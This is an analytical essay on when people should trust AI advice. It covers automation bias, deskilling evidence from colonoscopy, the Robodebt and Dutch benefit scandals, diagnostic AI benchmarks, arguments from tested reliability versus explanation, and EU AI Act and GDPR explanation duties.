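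Some overrides are dangerous, however. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Doctors and other prescribers there accepted 40% of the alerts they received. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Prescribers who overrode alerts less often may have made a smaller share of inappropriate overrides.

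Suppose that three in every 100 alerts justify changing the prescription. A doctor who dismisses all 100 without reading them is right 97 times, and a user who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 97% of the time does equally well. Both habits save effort, but both fail in the three cases where a person's attention would have made a difference. A low rate of false alarms is therefore as important in a warning system as a low error rate is in an adviser.

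### Loss of skill

Even a user who pays attention needs enough skill to recognise an error. Bainbridge observed that manual skills and knowledge fade without use, and thought the automated plants of her time still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She suggested that operators take the controls for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She found it ironic that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

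The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 such examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

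Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and this one was not randomised. Doctors may have used the AI more for some kinds of patient than for others, or the mix of patients may have changed with the season. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, some done before they had the AI, some with it, and some after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

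| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others in the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They mention a finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, a habit that might fade once the software is gone.

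But the Norwegian trial was too small to settle the question. By a rough calculation, its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The trial relied on doctors' own estimates of polyp size, whereas an adenoma has to be confirmed in the laboratory.

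Neither study followed anyone who had learned the job with AI from the start. Bainbridge worried most about that generation, who would have no earlier skill to fall back on.

### Using AI without trusting it

Large surveys suggest that people use AI even when they don't trust it, so a fall in trust may not limit the damage from its errors. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried as use spread.

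Software developers show the same pattern more sharply. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46% over the same year.

People's use of an AI tool can rise while their trust in it falls. One explanation is that a tool can be worth using without being trustworthy. Suppose an AI's draft saves a programmer 20 minutes when it is right and takes five minutes to check. If it is right 60% of the time, she gains seven minutes per draft on average, even though she can't safely use one unchecked. As she uses the tool more, she also sees more of its mistakes, which can lower her trust in it.

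But in the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes. Some may have had little choice, because their employers expect them to use AI or to work too fast to check its output. AI answers also appear in search engines and office software whether or not anyone has asked for them.

The survey questions also measure different things. People may think of facial recognition or job losses when asked whether they trust AI, then report using a chatbot for recipes when asked whether they use it. What people say also does not reliably predict whether they will follow a particular piece of advice, as Musso and Kappes's investment experiments showed. In a flight simulation, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews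 that they would only have reduced its power.

A company should not take growing use of its product as proof that the public trusts it, and a regulator should not count on public scepticism to protect people from bad advice.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Automated advice can affect people who never asked for it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks.

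A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and lawfully claim benefits in the second half. The program would average her income to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and treat her as having hidden income while on benefits. The mistaken assumption that people earn evenly through the year led the government to claim more than A$1.7 billion unlawfully from about 433,000 people.

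A letter that set out the calculation would have let her spot the error at once, because she knew when she had been out of work. The agency's letters left out the calculation, though recipients were better placed to check it than anyone at the agency. Instead, the agency asked people to confirm or correct their income, and many had to hunt for payslips from years before.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. It used a risk-scoring model to select claims for inspection. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of higher risk, and the officials who reviewed the selected claims were not told why a score was high. Parents could not find out either, and some who asked for their files received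 pages of blacked-out text.

In both affairs, the lack of reasons made it much harder for the people affected to prove their case, and for the staff handling it to see that many others had the same complaint. But reasons alone would not have prevented either affair. Dutch officials applied the law so harshly that a small mistake in the paperwork could cost a family its whole benefit, and Australian officials had received warnings that income averaging might be unlawful.

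The pandemic was also affecting trust in government at the time, so it is difficult to tell how much these affairs lowered it. The political consequences are clearer. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and a royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". An institution that passes on automated advice risks its own reputation. Ministers and agencies were blamed far more than the software, much as people in Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' experiment blamed the human adviser for a mistake that an AI had corrected.

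### Advisers better than their users

Both governments would have done better to reject the computer's advice more often. With the best current systems, though, routinely rejecting advice can do more harm than routinely accepting it.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI examines all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their theories as the results come in.

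EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes how researchers tested Microsoft's system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

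From those figures we can calculate the least a doctor would lose by ignoring the system. In 100 of the hard cases, the system is wrong in 17, so a doctor with references can be right where the system is wrong in at most 17. If she is right in all 17, then since she is right in 36 cases altogether, both are right in 19 and the system alone is right in 64. If she kept her own answer whenever the two disagreed, she would lose nearly four right diagnoses for each error she avoided. The ratio would be worse if she and the system tended to be right about the same cases. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 2.6 to one.

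So an average doctor working on cases like these would harm her patients if she thought only of avoiding over-reliance. She would do best to overrule the system only when she had a specific reason to think it was wrong, such as a symptom it had not taken into account.

The comparison favors the system in some respects. The doctors were generalists who worked alone, but specialists or teams normally handle such cases, as Sizov (2026) points out in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The study also did not measure whether anyone's health would improve.

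The system's advantage also depended heavily on whether the doctors had references. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the 2026 results, it was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references but only 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them.

The high scores come mainly from the underlying models rather than from Microsoft's panel of simulated experts. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 model was right 78.6% of the time by itself, and a version of the Microsoft system was right 79.9% of the time while cutting the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. Sizov also reports that much of the later improvement came from stronger underlying models. Other companies can use those models too, so the result applies more widely. Epocrates, a medical reference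 service, describes a separate study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

A hospital that adopted such a system and had a doctor check it would be giving her a task that Bainbridge called impossible. On the hardest cases, she would find the right diagnosis by herself about a third of the time. She might still catch some errors if the explanation named a decisive test she could check.

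Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The company has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes. The study should show whether the gap persists with real patients, but not which of the system's diagnoses the doctors would have rejected, since they will work independently of it.

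## Can trust rest on something other than explanations?

If a diagnostic system is more accurate than the doctor using it, she can't base her trust on her own inspection of its diagnoses. She could base her trust on evidence that the system works, as doctors do with most drugs. Some philosophers and medical researchers think such evidence is enough, even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers.

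### The argument from tested reliability

The argument has four premises:

1. It is reasonable to follow an adviser if there is good evidence that its advice is right more often than the available alternatives.
2. Tests on cases with known outcomes can supply that evidence, whether or not anyone understands how the adviser works.
3. Some AI systems have passed such tests on the kinds of cases they will meet in use.
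4. An explanation would be essential only if it exposed errors that good tests miss, and current explanations do not do this dependably.

If all four are true, it is reasonable to follow those systems without an explanation.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain how lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, treatments based on plausible explanations have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Researchers had hoped beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer, but in a trial, people who took it developed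 more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not.

London limits the argument to fields where knowledge of causes is patchy. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, so it is fair to expect them to explain their decisions. Doctors seldom understand causes that well, and their judgement is often as opaque as a neural network. London calls a general preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the harm that lower accuracy does to patients.

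The comparison with drugs has limits too. Drug trials measure recoveries and deaths, whereas most tests of AI measure accuracy on stored cases. London himself wants trials that compare AI systems with usual care, and the Swedish breast-screening trial is one of the few large ones. A developer can also change a model quickly, while aspirin always contains the same molecule.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It is well supported for heatmaps, which undid little of the harm from a biased pneumonia model, but less so for written arguments that readers can check, such as those that helped students with logic problems.

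### What counts as evidence of reliability

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to specify what evidence is needed to support the second premise. It adapts an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applied this idea to computer simulations, gives the example of someone who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable.

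Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm tends to give true outputs across a suitable range of cases. Durán sorts the evidence for that tendency into three kinds:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and results on new data.
- Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm's categories fit established knowledge and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
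- Social scrutiny includes other researchers' attempts to repeat the results, and their decision to accept or reject them.

Durán's main example shows why accuracy is not enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which cannot be seen in a face.

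Other critics noticed that in the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals did not. Testing the network on more photographs from the same sources would not have exposed this, but examining which features it responded to might have. Explanations can therefore be useful to the people who test a system even if its users do not need them.

Durán leaves open how to weigh the three kinds of evidence when they conflict, so a hospital could not use the theory to decide whether to trust a system with excellent accuracy figures but a failed replication. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another kind of evidence, whether people and the AI do better together than either does alone. This is a sensible addition because a hospital needs to know how its doctors perform with the system, which the system's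 own score does not show.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion from medical practice in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not whether the model detected anything meaningful there, so the doctor has to guess. They recommend validating models thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead, and keeping explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. Ghassemi also co-wrote a paper with Afroogh and many others, which proposes that qualified experts certify AI systems by testing their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

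Validation has a cost that is easy to underestimate. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Tests are much better at showing that a system is good on average than that it never fails badly. A system that makes no errors on 300 cases could still have an error rate of 1%. Showing that it makes no more than one disastrous error in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without such an error, and another 30,000 for each group of patients that might respond differently.

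### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often don't have to choose between an unexplained black box and a badly explained one. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that simple models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income.

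Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. The rules are the whole model, so they explain its predictions faithfully, and a defendant can see at once whether the court has the wrong age or number of offences.

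London discusses a case that shows both the appeal and the risk of this approach. Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The lower death rate was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, patients with asthma might have died. Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model because they could correct its score for asthma.

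London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had validated it for. That is true, but the model would have passed a test on old records, since those records contain the same pattern. A trial would have found the fault only after some patients had gone without treatment, so in this case inspecting the model was quicker and safer than testing it.

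The better reply to Rudin is that her argument applies only to some tasks. No short list of rules can match a large neural network at interpreting contracts or X-rays. There is little reason to use anything other than a readable model when it is equally accurate, but when it is less accurate, the extra errors harm someone. Rudin's own proposal allows for this, since it would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs as well.

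In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue against London that a less accurate system that doctors understand could save more lives than a more accurate one that they misuse or ignore, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor uses it well. This could well be true of some systems, but it is a prediction about what doctors will do, so the argument still depends on testing, in this case a trial of doctors using each system.

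### Reasons that people can contest

A model's accuracy gives a lender a reason to use it, but it is a much weaker reason for an applicant to trust the model when she thinks the lender has refused her by mistake. If the model is right about 97% of applicants, the other 3% still need a way to show that it is wrong about them.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by planning how to meet an institution's rules and holding it to account for its mistakes. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, makes the practical case in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know why a company turned them down. People affected by a decision may also know things that no test of the model includes.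 Those who received Robodebt demands, for example, knew when they had been out of work.

One reply is that an applicant may not need an explanation of the model. She needs to see the data the lender used about her and to get a fresh review by someone who can reverse the decision. An appeal court can correct a judge without knowing what the judge was thinking. Human reasons can be rationalisations too, as London points out, but we still let judges decide cases.

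This deals with wrong facts but not with unfair criteria. If a lender marks applicants down for their postcode, an applicant who learns only that her postcode was recorded correctly has nothing to object to. She, or an auditor acting for many applicants, has to find out what counted against her. The demand for reasons is therefore strongest when an institution decides what someone is entitled to. It is weaker for a diagnosis, because doctor and patient both want the right answer and a reliable tool serves them both.

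### When the cases or the model change

A good track record is evidence about cases like those in the record. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. If 5% of cases are unusual, it is right 97.6% of the time. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are unusual, the same AI is right 84.5% of the time.

Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account it did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Hospitals there could not assume that the American record applied to them, though their doctors were not necessarily right.

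Wong and colleagues (2021) provide a clearer case in their test of a widely used American program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure used for the face classifier, but the program scored 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all admitted patients.

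Someone who understood a model thoroughly might foresee such failures, but Mayne and colleagues' tests showed that current explanations do not provide that much understanding. The most practical response is to gather separate evidence for each new setting and each new version. Outsiders discovered the sepsis program's failure this way, by testing the program on local patients.

Basing trust on trials with real patients is difficult for language models, because a trial can take years and developers replace their models every few months. By the time the results appear, the tested version may no longer be on sale. Developers can rerun a stored set of test cases in hours to catch a general decline after an update, but this would not show whether doctors respond differently to the new version's advice.

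### Safeguards that do not depend on the user

Users cannot do most of this testing themselves. Several safeguards protect them whether or not they notice an error.

| Safeguard | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial before release | Shows whether people do better with the system than without it | Slow, and too small to find rare harms |
| Monitoring after release | Detects falls in accuracy | Needs true outcomes, which may come late or never |
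| Independent audit | Finds faults the developer missed or did not report | The auditor needs access to the system and its data |
| Liability | Gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors | Victims have to know about the error and prove it |
| Automatic checking | Stops a wrong answer before anyone acts on it | Works only for questions with exact criteria |

A trial matters most when no expert will review the output. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. They decided in advance that the system had to detect at least 85% of people with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it onto the market that year.

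Monitoring is harder when a decision makes it impossible to see whether it was a mistake. A lender who refuses an applicant, for example, doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid. She could approve a small random sample of the applicants she would otherwise refuse and track whether they repay, though some would default. A hospital could also have specialists review a random sample of AI diagnoses, including those that its doctors had accepted without hesitation.

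Liability works best when it falls on whoever can fix the fault. Paying for a wrong diagnosis may make one doctor more careful, whereas the developer can correct the same error for every patient. However, many victims of bad advice lose too little to justify suing, and others never learn the advice was wrong.

### Answers a machine can check

In mathematics, people can trust a proof without an explanation from the AI that found it if a computer can check the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, followed a day later. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

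In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from the axioms or from earlier results under fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if even one fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how the author found it or how convincing it sounds, and anyone can run it again.

Understanding can then come later. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes another result from OpenAI's AI, a Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed to be true, was that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. They could work on making the result easier to follow without first having to wonder whether it was true.

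People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to ask. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to read.

Few everyday decisions can work like this. Whether a borrower will repay does not follow from any set of axioms, and whether a patient should accept a risky operation depends partly on what she values. Even when a calculation is exact, its premises may be false. The arithmetic in the Robodebt scheme was right, so a checker would have approved every division even though the assumption behind them was wrong.

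Software can still check parts of everyday advice. It can confirm that a court ruling exists and contains the words a chatbot quotes from it, that the figures in a tax return add up, or that a dose is below the listed maximum. But it cannot confirm that the ruling applies to the client's case, and a user who sees that the quotation was verified may assume that the legal argument was too.

### What the law requires

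The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both evidence of reliability and explanations. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services (including credit), or regulated products, such as many medical devices.

| Rule | Duty | Listed uses | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
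| Article 13 | The provider supplies usable instructions, including tested accuracy | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | The provider makes effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | The organisation using the system explains its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first two duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that guidance on how to monitor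 systems after release is not due until September 2027.

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the accuracy measured in testing, the circumstances that could lower it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. This is close to what London and Ghassemi recommend.

The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to override the system and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. There is little reason to expect awareness alone to help much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors.

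The Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which consolidates the start dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

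Older data-protection law covers some of the same ground. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules can apply even when a person signs off on the decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

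The US law that the FDA applies exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if doctors can examine the grounds for its advice and do not have to rely mainly on the advice itself. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. An explanation can therefore let a product avoid the testing that Ghassemi and colleagues want in place of explanations. The exemption makes sense if doctors do examine the grounds, but in many experiments people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

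For AI that does count as a device, the FDA can approve in advance a plan that specifies what the maker intends to change and how it will test each new version. This partly addresses the concern that a track record no longer applies once the model changes, but only for changes the maker foresaw.

### Can a misleading explanation satisfy the law?

The European court came close to this question in a case described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. The information she had received therefore did not explain the refusal.

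The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision" (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, says that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice. (The "must not" in the translated title means "need not".) If the company claims that details are trade secrets, it can give them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

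An invented reason should fail this test because it does not describe what the company did. Article 86, unlike Article 13, does not use the word "correct", but a false explanation could hardly be "meaningful".

True but misleading explanations are a harder problem because applicants may have no reason to suspect that something is missing. LIME and SHAP can rank the same applicant's income and missed payment in opposite orders without either being wrong, so a lender could pick the less embarrassing ranking. A bank could truthfully say that a loan officer made the final decision and leave out that she accepts 99% of the AI's recommendations.

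Explanations that make a testable claim would be harder to abuse. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 300 euros more a month, an auditor can enter that income and rerun the model. The applicant can't do this herself, but a regulator could check a thousand refusals this way and fine a lender whose explanations failed the test.
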